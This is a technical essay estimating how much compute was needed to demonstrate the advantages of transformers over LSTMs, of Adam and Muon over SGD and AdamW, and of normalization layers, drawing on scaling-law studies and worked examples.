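The convolutional system also processes all positions in parallel, so parallel training alone can't explain why the transformer won. But the convolutional system needs more operations to connect two words the farther apart they are.

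Vaswani and colleagues calculated the compute figures by multiplying the training time by the number of chips and by an assumed speed, 9.5 trillion operations a second for each of their eight P100s. Twelve hours at that speed gives the 3.3 × 10^18 for the smaller model. This method also counts time when a chip was waiting, so the figure for a recurrent system includes operations it never performed. Counting six operations per parameter per token instead, and assuming each token passes through only about half of the model, gives roughly 10^18 FLOP for the smaller transformer and 10^19 for the larger.

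The paper reports 18 variants of the smaller model besides the main runs. Counting operations for all of them gives almost exactly Barnett's total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. An estimate based on chip time would give about 10^20 FLOP for the same runs.

Neither total includes the unpublished work. The paper credits Niki Parmar, one of its authors, with testing "countless model variants", and Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention. A year earlier, Uszkoreit had co-written a paper on a model that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the idea had already worked on a simpler task.

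### Small tests of the transformer

One of the 18 variants had 28 million parameters and took about 4 × 10^17 operations to train, which an H100 could do in under 20 minutes. On the development sentences, it scored 1.3 points below the smaller main model. If the gap were the same on the test sentences, it would score about 26.0, level with the best earlier single system in the table.

The transformer also did well with little data. Vaswani and colleagues trained one on 40,000 examples to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, with almost no tuning for the task. It scored 91.3, against 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network of the same general type, although a more specialized recurrent model reached 91.7.

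Speech is the main counterexample. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the transformer improved faster. Halving the avoidable loss took 64 times more compute with LSTMs and 34 times more with transformers. These figures imply that the transformer's relative efficiency rises about 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 1.9-fold in the language experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

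The overhead that Sanderson and colleagues blame probably explains only part of the LSTM's lead at small sizes. According to Droppo and Elibol's operation counts, comparing every token with every other takes more operations than the rest of a transformer layer only when the input is more than six times as long as the layer is wide. For their smallest transformer, that length is nearly eight seconds of audio, which is long for a voice command.

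So a researcher who tested only small speech models would have kept the LSTM, but testing several sizes would have shown the transformer catching up. The choice was easier with more resources. *Transformer in action* (2020) reports a comparison on speech datasets of 9,000 to 2.2 million hours, and cites the same team's earlier finding that a transformer was significantly more accurate than an LSTM that reads in both directions, and faster to run.

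Small comparisons can also mislead because of tuning. A month after the transformer paper, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, automatically tuned ordinary LSTMs and two newer recurrent designs that had reportedly beaten them, but didn't test a transformer. On Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, the LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3, while the newer designs reached 59.7 and 62.2 at the same size. Lower perplexity is better, so the published ranking was wrong.

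An LSTM of that size from 2014 had scored 78.4, so better tuning and newer ways to prevent overfitting had improved the LSTM by more than the designs differed from one another. The settings also didn't transfer well between datasets. An LSTM tuned on Penn Treebank scored 83.2 on WikiText-2, another small dataset, and 69.1 after Melis and colleagues tuned it there. The search took about 1,500 trials for one model, so even runs that each need little compute can add up to a comparison that needs a lot.

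The transformer's lead is too large to dismiss in this way. The improvement from 78.4 to 58.3 is a drop in loss of 0.30. In Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, the transformer's loss at 10^16 FLOP is about 0.56 below the LSTM's. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but to catch up, the LSTM would need another improvement nearly twice as large as the one it got in those three years.

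### Where the LSTM falls behind

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, excluding the vocabulary table. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where a good prediction can draw on more of the earlier text.

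A likely reason is that an LSTM must store everything it has read in a vector of fixed size, while a transformer keeps a key and a value for every token. *M²RNN* (2026) argues that the size of an LSTM's memory is the main reason it trails both transformers and newer recurrent networks. Using a longer vector takes much more computation, because the matrix that updates it grows with the square of the vector's length.

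Just as a test of residual connections using little compute worked if the network was deep enough, a test here needs long enough text. A small model tested on long passages could reveal the LSTM's weakness, which a much larger experiment on short sentences might miss.

### From an eightfold gain to a thousandfold one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and reverted its components one at a time. Most of the components improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Rotary embeddings improved it by a factor of 1.44, and the choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5 percent.

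Then they compared their modern transformer with an LSTM. At a loss of 5.3, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gave 21.7. Even after including generous estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers, they reached only about 76, so the small-scale gains were far too small to explain a factor of 22,000.

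So they trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line to the rest:

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Avoidable loss of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Avoidable loss of 2.5 | 29 |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | 77 |
| Typical compute in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352 |

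Only the first of these figures is based on runs that reached the loss in question. According to the fitted line, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reduce its avoidable loss to 2.5, roughly eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run. The last figure is for a transformer trained with the older, less efficient split of compute between parameters and data.

Correcting that split adds a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute, and everything else adds about 2.6. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

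| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better split of parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

This is the source of the 88 percent figure for scale-dependent changes. The figure is a share of only the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which is smaller than the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their own exponents could account for the difference. They also treat mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. If that gain grows with compute, the share of progress that depends on scale changes.

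### Objections to the extrapolation

Epoch AI objects to extrapolating across some five orders of magnitude. It also points out that whether a gain depends on scale might itself depend on the scale, so a steeper line in small models may not stay steeper in larger ones. The range of 485 to 35,860 for the total gain also depends on holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed while the exponents vary. Holding the formula's coefficient fixed instead gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses at the scales where Gundlach and colleagues had measured them.

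The LSTM baseline is a more serious problem. Gundlach and colleagues kept it at a single layer and enlarged it only by widening it, up to 384 units. In the largest LSTM, the table for the 50,257-token vocabulary held about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had 16 layers and about 17 million parameters outside its vocabulary table.

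Gundlach and colleagues checked this choice and found that a two-layer LSTM was worse at every size they tried and had a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol likewise found that an LSTM works best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. But by that rule, an LSTM should get deeper as it grows. One layer may be the right design at 10^16 FLOP, but at 10^22 the study's line still describes a one-layer LSTM, which nobody would build at that scale.

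The training set-up may also have affected the result, but it is hard to tell which model it favoured. The LSTM's error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, a setting taken from Melis and colleagues, which would hurt the LSTM because the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of a sequence. But 128 tokens is short, which may have helped the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs do best near the beginning of a text.

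Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of 11 widths. They accept that a wider search might find much better settings for LSTMs, and note that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well. Just removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so an old training recipe can be far from optimal on new data.

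### Progress relative to what?

If a gain grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline architecture. Suppose a laboratory trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design with more compute every year and invents nothing. Measured against an LSTM, its models become about 63 percent more efficient each year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. They show no progress against an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the mixture-of-experts design is twice as efficient at any amount of compute.

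The estimate of 22,000 has the same weakness. Much of it may reflect how inefficiently the methods of 2012 would have used the compute of 2023, though nobody would have used them at that scale. Such a number is therefore poor evidence of a steady flow of new ideas.

This makes the study hard to use as a forecast. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind it, published a summary of the first version, which put the scale-dependent share at 91 percent at a somewhat higher level of compute. One reader concluded that AI systems could not improve themselves quickly through software alone. Another concluded that they could, since a third change of the same kind might bring another enormous gain. The data fit both conclusions because they don't show how often such changes happen.

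### Recurrent networks since the transformer

Newer recurrent networks give some idea of how much of the gap comes from recurrence itself. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, stores its memory in a matrix instead of a vector and can process all positions in parallel during training. Like a transformer, it alternates feed-forward layers with layers that mix information between tokens.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a recurrent network, with a transformer modelled on Llama 2 in 672 training runs of 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute. The set-up favoured xLSTM because the training sequences were 8,192 tokens long, and attention takes a large share of a transformer's computation at that length. The recurrent layers needed less compute, which left more for a bigger model.

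This doesn't prove that recurrence is better. Beck and colleagues measured loss but not performance on practical tasks, and they didn't test mixture-of-experts models or hybrids of the two designs. Some of them work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and one, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM. But the transformer didn't pull ahead even in their largest runs, which used nearly a million times more compute than the LSTM runs of Gundlach and colleagues.

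A closer relative of the old LSTM does slightly worse than a transformer. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train modified LSTMs in parallel. With about 400 million parameters and 10.5 billion tokens, or roughly 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, the modified LSTM had a perplexity of 18.4, compared with 17.0 for a transformer and 16.5 for Mamba2, another modern recurrent design. If the slope that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers applies here, the modified LSTM would need only about twice as much compute to match the transformer. Their lines imply that the one-layer LSTM would need about 60 times as much at that scale.

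Much of the thousandfold gain therefore probably comes from the transformer as a whole, including its depth, feed-forward layers and parallel training, rather than from attention alone. In *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), a recurrent network trained to imitate a teacher network seemed to match it more closely as both grew, which hints that the gap can shrink with size. Those tests used only TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories.

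### Seeing the lead and foreseeing its growth

In language, a very small experiment was enough to show that the transformer was better. The LSTM reached a loss of 5.3 with less than 10^16 FLOP. At that loss, replacing it with an early transformer accounted for about a factor of 6 of the 7.9-fold gain. No other change that Gundlach and colleagues tested reached a factor of 2, so a researcher ranking these inventions by small tests alone would have put the transformer first.

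Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent inventions "may appear modest at small scales". The transformer's sixfold saving at small scale was modest only compared with its later gain, and it would have been an excellent reason to keep working on the architecture.

Predicting a gain of several hundredfold was much harder. A team had the hardware to compare the slopes in 2017, since the study's final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia launched that year, but few would have thought to. Vaswani and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes without training LSTMs alongside them, and a 2017 study of scaling had found that architecture made little difference to the exponent. Anyone who trusted that study would have expected the transformer's advantage to stay about the same with scale. The right experiment would have let a team predict that the advantage would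 grow, but not whether it would reach 50-fold or 5,000-fold.

The earliest convincing evidence for the transformer was the smaller model's English-to-German result in "Attention Is All You Need". Training that model took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP by the paper's own figure, or about 10^18 by a count of operations. All the runs in the paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Language researchers adopted the transformer within one to two years, and GPT-1 and Google's BERT both appeared in 2018, but LSTMs were still widely used in speech recognition in 2020.

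## Adam and other adaptive optimizers

Vaswani and colleagues trained the first transformers in 2017 with Adam, an optimizer then about two and a half years old. Its inventors had tested it on handwritten digits, film reviews and small photographs. Nearly all large language models have since used Adam or a close variant.

### How Adam chooses its steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each parameter's gradient from a small random batch of examples and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

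new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so most people follow a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. But all parameters still share one learning rate. If one parameter's gradients are 100 times larger than another's, a rate that suits the first will barely move the second.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, solved this by giving each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

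m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

Both start at zero, so they are far too low at first. Adam corrects this bias at step t by dividing m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t. It then moves the parameter by

−0.001 × corrected m / (√corrected v + 10^-8)

Here is the first step for two parameters whose gradients differ 100-fold:

| | Parameter A | Parameter B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.005 |
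| m | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| v | 0.00025 | 0.000000025 |
| Corrected m | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Corrected v | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| Adam's step | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| SGD's step at the same learning rate | −0.0005 | −0.000005 |

Adam moves both parameters equally far. If A's next gradient is −0.3, the two gradients nearly cancel in m but not in v, and the step shrinks to about 0.0002. So Adam takes full steps when successive gradients agree and small ones when they conflict. Without the bias correction, the first step would be about three times too long.

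Multiplying every gradient by ten would leave Adam's steps unchanged. This is why a learning rate of 0.001 is a reasonable first guess for many networks, whereas a good rate for SGD depends on how large the gradients are.

### Digits, reviews and photographs

Adam combined AdaGrad, which does well when some inputs are rare, with RMSProp, which does well when the distribution of gradients changes during training. Kingma and Ba compared Adam with these and other optimizers on several small problems, searching a dense grid of hyperparameters for each optimizer.

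On MNIST, a linear classifier learned about as fast with Adam as with SGD with momentum, and more slowly with AdaGrad. Each IMDB film review was represented as a list of 10,000 words marked present or absent, so most entries were zero. On these reviews, AdaGrad did much better than SGD, and Adam matched AdaGrad. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on MNIST with dropout, Adam did better than all the other optimizers tested. On CIFAR-10, AdaGrad started fast but fell far behind, and Adam was only marginally better than SGD.

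Adam's advantage over the best rival was often small or zero, so these results don't suggest a landmark invention. But the best rival changed from one comparison to the next, and Adam was at or near the top in all of them.

The MNIST network has about 1.8 million parameters, so even 200 passes through the 60,000 images would take only 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 could do in a third of a second. Training the convolutional network for 45 passes through CIFAR-10 took about 6 × 10^14 FLOP. Both runs were small even for 2014. All the runs that Kingma and Ba report, including some 60 of a small autoencoder with and without bias correction, took roughly 5 × 10^15 FLOP in total. The hyperparameter search took more compute, but even if it multiplied the total by 20, the paper would have needed only about 10^17 FLOP, or four minutes on an H100.

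### The case against Adam in 2017

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) wrote in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam had become the default in many deep learning frameworks, which they thought was a mistake. They compared Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp with SGD on CIFAR-10 and on three language tasks with LSTMs, tuning the learning rate for each method and running each experiment five times.

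SGD gave the best results on new data in all four tasks. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 7.65 percent of test images, compared with 9.60 percent for the best adaptive method. The gap was sometimes tiny. On a task that required parsing the grammar of sentences, SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. Adam reached its best after 6 passes through the data, while SGD took 18 to match that score. Adaptive methods often led early in training and then levelled off, so a short test would have favoured them even though SGD gave better final results.

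Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods "are not advantageous for machine learning" and admitted they weren't sure why Adam was so popular.

Later that year, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) identified a flaw in how people used Adam. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which helps prevent overfitting. Common software did this by adding a term to the gradient. That works with SGD, but Adam divides the term by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so in the example above, parameter A would shrink 100 times more slowly than an equally large parameter B. Their version, AdamW, subtracts the decay separately. It generalized much better than Adam and could compete with SGD on image classification.

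The experiments validating AdamW's correction to Adam used about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in total, according to Barnett, a few thousand times the compute behind the results in the original Adam paper.

### Why transformers favour Adam

SGD might have remained the standard choice if researchers had kept working mainly on images. But it worked so badly on transformers that some researchers reported it could not train them at all. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reviews the proposed explanations.

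An early explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD was gradient noise. Gradients from text occasionally take extreme values, which can make SGD take large steps in the wrong direction, while Adam limits their effect by dividing by √v. Kunstner and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the gradient from the whole dataset at once, which removes the sampling noise. Adam's lead grew instead of disappearing.

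Kunstner and colleagues then pointed to rare words. Most tokens in a vocabulary seldom occur, so the parameters for predicting them get little gradient, and SGD learns them very slowly. They found the same gap between Adam and SGD outside language when some classes were much rarer than others, and it vanished when they balanced the classes. In hindsight, the film review experiment in the Adam paper was a hint of this, since plain SGD also struggled there with rare words, though they were inputs rather than prediction targets.

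Another explanation is that curvature, or how fast the gradient changes, differs so much between parts of a transformer that no single learning rate suits them all. In support of this, Adam also beats SGD on transformers that classify images, where rare words can't be the reason. The two explanations are compatible, because rare words and uneven curvature both leave SGD with one step size for parameters that need different ones. In another experiment, using adaptive steps in only the normalization layers and the final layer closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam.

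Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD would work. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per run, at several batch sizes. SGD matched Adam with 64 sequences per batch and well-chosen settings, but did much worse with 1,024. In longer runs with small batches, SGD beat Adam on models of 410 million and one billion parameters. Training the larger model took five days on one A100.

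None of the earlier explanations directly accounts for this result. The noise theory predicts the opposite, because small batches are noisier, and the text and the architecture were the same at every batch size. But larger batches do mean fewer steps for a fixed amount of text, and Adam can make more progress with each step while SGD can't. SGD also caught up at larger batch sizes when it had enough steps.

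This makes Adam much more valuable in practice than a test with small batches would suggest. A cluster of thousands of chips needs large batches to keep them all busy, so training with SGD would waste most of the hardware. The effect of batch size also complicates Gundlach and colleagues' finding that Adam's gain over SGD is scale-invariant, since real training runs tend to use larger batches as they grow. A researcher could still have discovered SGD's weakness with large batches in small experiments by varying the batch size, because a small model can train on large batches.

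### Muon and the speed contests

Adam treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, uses the fact that they form a matrix. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, which one can factor as

M = U Σ V^T

U and V hold a set of directions, and Σ holds the strength of the update in each. Muon discards Σ and uses U V^T, so a direction that was 100 times weaker than another now gets equal weight. Exact factoring would be slow, so Muon approximates U V^T with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Most versions still use AdamW for the word embeddings, the normalization layers and the output layer.

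Muon came out of *modded nanogpt*, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon in October 2024 and cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. At normal efficiency, the 24.9-minute run took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Muon also cut the time to reach 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100, according to PyPI's *Muon optimizer*.

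Jordan distrusts papers on new optimizers. "I only trust speedruns," he wrote, in a remark quoted in varunneal's post on later improvements to Muon. He has a point, because the baseline in a speedrun is the previous record, and rivals have more reason to tune it well than researchers have to tune the method they hope to beat in a paper. But a speedrun tests only one model size.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, tested Muon on much larger models in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates for each matrix. It then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times as much as the speedrun. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, followed within a year of Muon's first record.

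*Dion3* (2026) attributes part of this success to fortunate engineering. Muon needs whole matrices, but large training systems usually split them among chips. Moonshot's software happened to keep most matrices intact, and its models consisted mainly of small sub-networks whose matrices were quick to process. A company with a different setup might have found Muon much less practical, and a contest on eight chips would not have shown this.

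### The disputed size of Muon's gain

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that new optimizers train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. They tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model, so a poor baseline alone could explain many of the claims. Muon and similar methods still outperformed the tuned AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew.

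Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, replied that the new optimizers may have been the badly tuned ones. A full search for the best settings of every large model would take too much compute, so researchers estimate them from smaller models. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules they had worked out for each optimizer, the new optimizers' gain held steady as models grew, but with the wrong rules it quickly vanished.

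| Study | Parameters | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 400 million to 1.5 billion | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 1.4 |

These studies cover almost the same range of sizes, so most of the disagreement must come from the settings. Small errors matter because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute, which is the entire gain they measured.

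The amount of hardware can also affect the ranking. Semenov and colleagues ran another comparison, in which two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size was the main reason. Semenov's team apparently used one to eight H100s, where small batches are convenient. Wen's team had the equivalent of about twelve and used batches at least four times larger.

Recent results support the idea that Muon's advantage lasts, especially with large batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports that Muon and a related method, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW in training models of up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Muon's advantage over AdamW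 therefore grows with batch size, as AdamW's advantage over SGD does.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a proposed improvement to Muon's weight decay and found that about 90 percent of the reported gain disappeared at small scale when the older version was tuned equally carefully. But the remaining gain grew from about 10 percent of the original gap to about 21 percent as the models grew eightfold.

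Training on fewer tokens doesn't always take less time, because each Muon step requires more computation. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested small models and found that Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on language for equal training time. A randomly chosen setting also hurt Muon's performance more. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon eventually reached a lower loss at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner. Wen and colleagues say good engineering can keep Muon's overhead below 10 percent for language models.

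The loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that once models had trained on enough text, those trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. A small test with little text would favour Muon and not show the reversal.

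### What the first benchmarks could show

Kingma and Ba's benchmarks correctly showed that Adam works on many problems with little tuning. They could not show that Adam would matter most for transformers, which had not yet been invented. More compute in 2014 would hardly have helped, since a larger experiment on images would probably have made SGD look better. Once transformers existed, a run of about 10^18 FLOP with large batches was enough to show how much worse they train without Adam.

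The earliest convincing evidence for Adam took about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, enough to train the MNIST network once with Adam and once with a rival optimizer. The experiments reported in the original paper took roughly 5 × 10^15 FLOP, or perhaps 10^17 including the hyperparameter search. Adam became a common default within two and a half years, though many image researchers preferred SGD until about 2018.

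## Normalization layers

Normalization layers keep the signals inside a network to a sensible size, much as Adam does for the network's updates. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the first modern version two months after Adam and showed that it made a Google image network train many times faster. The paper's explanation of why it worked is probably wrong.

### Three formulas and one vector

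Batch normalization and layer normalization replace each signal x with

output = g × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + b

The network learns g and b, which let it restore the original scale if that works better, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Batch normalization takes the mean and variance of one neuron's signal across all the examples in the current batch. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, took them across all the neurons in a layer for a single example. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that only the rescaling mattered and left out the mean. Their version, RMSNorm, is

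output = g × x / √(mean of x² + ε)

The four signals (1, 7, 1, 7) have a mean of 4, a variance of 9 and a mean square of 25. This example omits g, b and ε.

| Method | What the four numbers are | Subtract | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One neuron's signal for four examples | 4 | 3 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| Layer normalization | Four neurons' signals for one example | 4 | 3 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
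| RMSNorm | Four neurons' signals for one example | nothing | 5 | (0.2, 1.4, 0.2, 1.4) |

Multiplying all four signals by 10 changes none of the results. Adding 10 to each of them changes only RMSNorm's.

### From digits to ImageNet

Ioffe and Szegedy first tested batch normalization on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The network with normalization learned faster and classified new digits more accurately than the one without it. Each run took about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP, so an H100 could do the arithmetic for both networks in a hundredth of a second.

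This result was only preliminary evidence. The network used the old S-shaped neurons, which stop learning when their input is far from zero, so keeping signals near zero was bound to help. By 2015 most image networks used the newer type of neuron from AlexNet, which doesn't have this problem for positive inputs.

The ImageNet test used the newer neurons in a variant of GoogLeNet:

| Network | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
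|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalization and other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's main result, the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone cut the steps by a factor of 2.3. The rest came from a higher learning rate combined with changes such as removing dropout and shuffling the data more thoroughly. Some of those changes might have helped the original network too, but Ioffe and Szegedy didn't test them separately. The original network couldn't have used the higher learning rate, though, because at 0.0075 its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

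GoogLeNet was designed to use at most about 1.5 billion multiply-adds per picture, and this variant needed roughly 30 percent more. With 32 pictures per step, training the original network took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, over six million times as much as an MNIST run. That is slightly above the limit for a small-scale experiment today and about four times the trend for record-setting systems at the end of 2015.

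A smaller experiment would have been enough. In 2018 a team at MIT trained a standard convolutional network, with the newer neurons, on CIFAR-10. Batch normalization raised test accuracy from 80 to 83 percent and made training much faster. Such a run takes a few times 10^15 FLOP, or several seconds on an H100.

### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Batch normalization makes a network's output for one picture depend on the other pictures in the batch. The averages it takes across the batch become unreliable when batches are small, and it isn't clear how to compute them for texts of different lengths. Layer normalization avoids both problems.

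Ba and colleagues tested layer normalization on six tasks, most of them with recurrent networks. One network, with 3.7 million parameters, learned to produce handwriting from pen strokes. With layer normalization, it reached a similar final result much sooner. Even 100 passes through the data would have taken about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. They also trained a small MNIST network with 4 examples per batch instead of 128, and layer normalization still worked well. This tiny network was enough to test small batches, which were a concern for very large models spread over many machines.

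The choice of task mattered more than the amount of compute. Ba and colleagues found that batch normalization worked better than layer normalization in convolutional networks, and Zhang and Sennrich later found that layer normalization could make these networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sennrich's network misclassified 8.96 percent of test images with no normalization, 8.25 percent with batch normalization and 10.49 percent with layer normalization. Someone who tested layer normalization only on small photographs would have dropped it, although the transformer adopted it a year after it was invented.

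Zhang and Sennrich wanted the benefit of layer normalization with less computing time. In one recurrent translation system, layer normalization made each training step 67 percent slower, which offset much of the time saved by needing fewer steps. Their method, RMSNorm, translated about equally well and took 25 percent less time than layer normalization. They report time savings of 7 to 64 percent across their models, but the 64 percent comes from a variant that estimates the scale from a sixteenth of the signals. RMSNorm itself saved at most 41 percent.

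In a transformer, RMSNorm saved only 7 percent of training time, because transformers do fewer normalizations one after another. The transformer scored 26.8 on English-to-German translation with RMSNorm and 26.6 with layer normalization. Without any normalization, it failed to train and scored 0. Each of these runs took about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, so a small experiment was enough to show that this transformer depended on normalization. The recurrent systems had trained without normalization and scored only slightly worse than with it.

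### Why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy thought that batch normalization reduces what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, so when those layers change, the distribution of its inputs changes too and it has to adapt again. Fixing the mean and variance of the inputs should therefore speed up learning. In their MNIST network, batch normalization did make the input distributions much steadier.

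In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They added random noise after each batch normalization layer and changed the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network with no normalization, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized one.

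They also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changed after an update to the earlier layers. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, it raised the shift from almost none to a great deal, yet the network still learned far better with it.

The noise experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the layer helps by keeping distributions steady. But the noise was moderate and the signals stayed in a workable range, so the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler idea that the layer helps by keeping them there.

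Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the parameters move. A gradient gives the slope only at the current point, but if the slope changes slowly, the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step, so the learning rate can be higher. They found that early in training, gradients along the direction of a step varied nearly 100 times less with batch normalization than without it.

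Other explanations focus on the effective learning rate. If normalization follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, because the normalization divides the doubling out again. The gradient for those weights halves. A step half as long, on weights twice as large, turns the weight vector only a quarter as far, so

effective learning rate ∝ learning rate / (length of the weight vector)²

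The length of the weight vector has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and each plain gradient step makes the vector longer. A learning rate that is too high makes the weights grow quickly, which lowers the effective learning rate again. This would explain why the normalized ImageNet network could use a learning rate 30 times that of the original network.

Ioffe and Szegedy had already worked out that larger weights get smaller gradients, but treated this as a side benefit. Ba and colleagues described weight growth as implicitly reducing the learning rate. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) develops a related idea, that training speeds up because normalization separates the length of the weights from their direction.

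These explanations partly overlap, since a smoother loss and a self-correcting step size both make a high learning rate safe. But the effective-learning-rate explanation doesn't apply directly to many current transformers, which normalize a layer's input before multiplying it by the weights. Ba and colleagues point out that with this order, doubling the weights changes the output.

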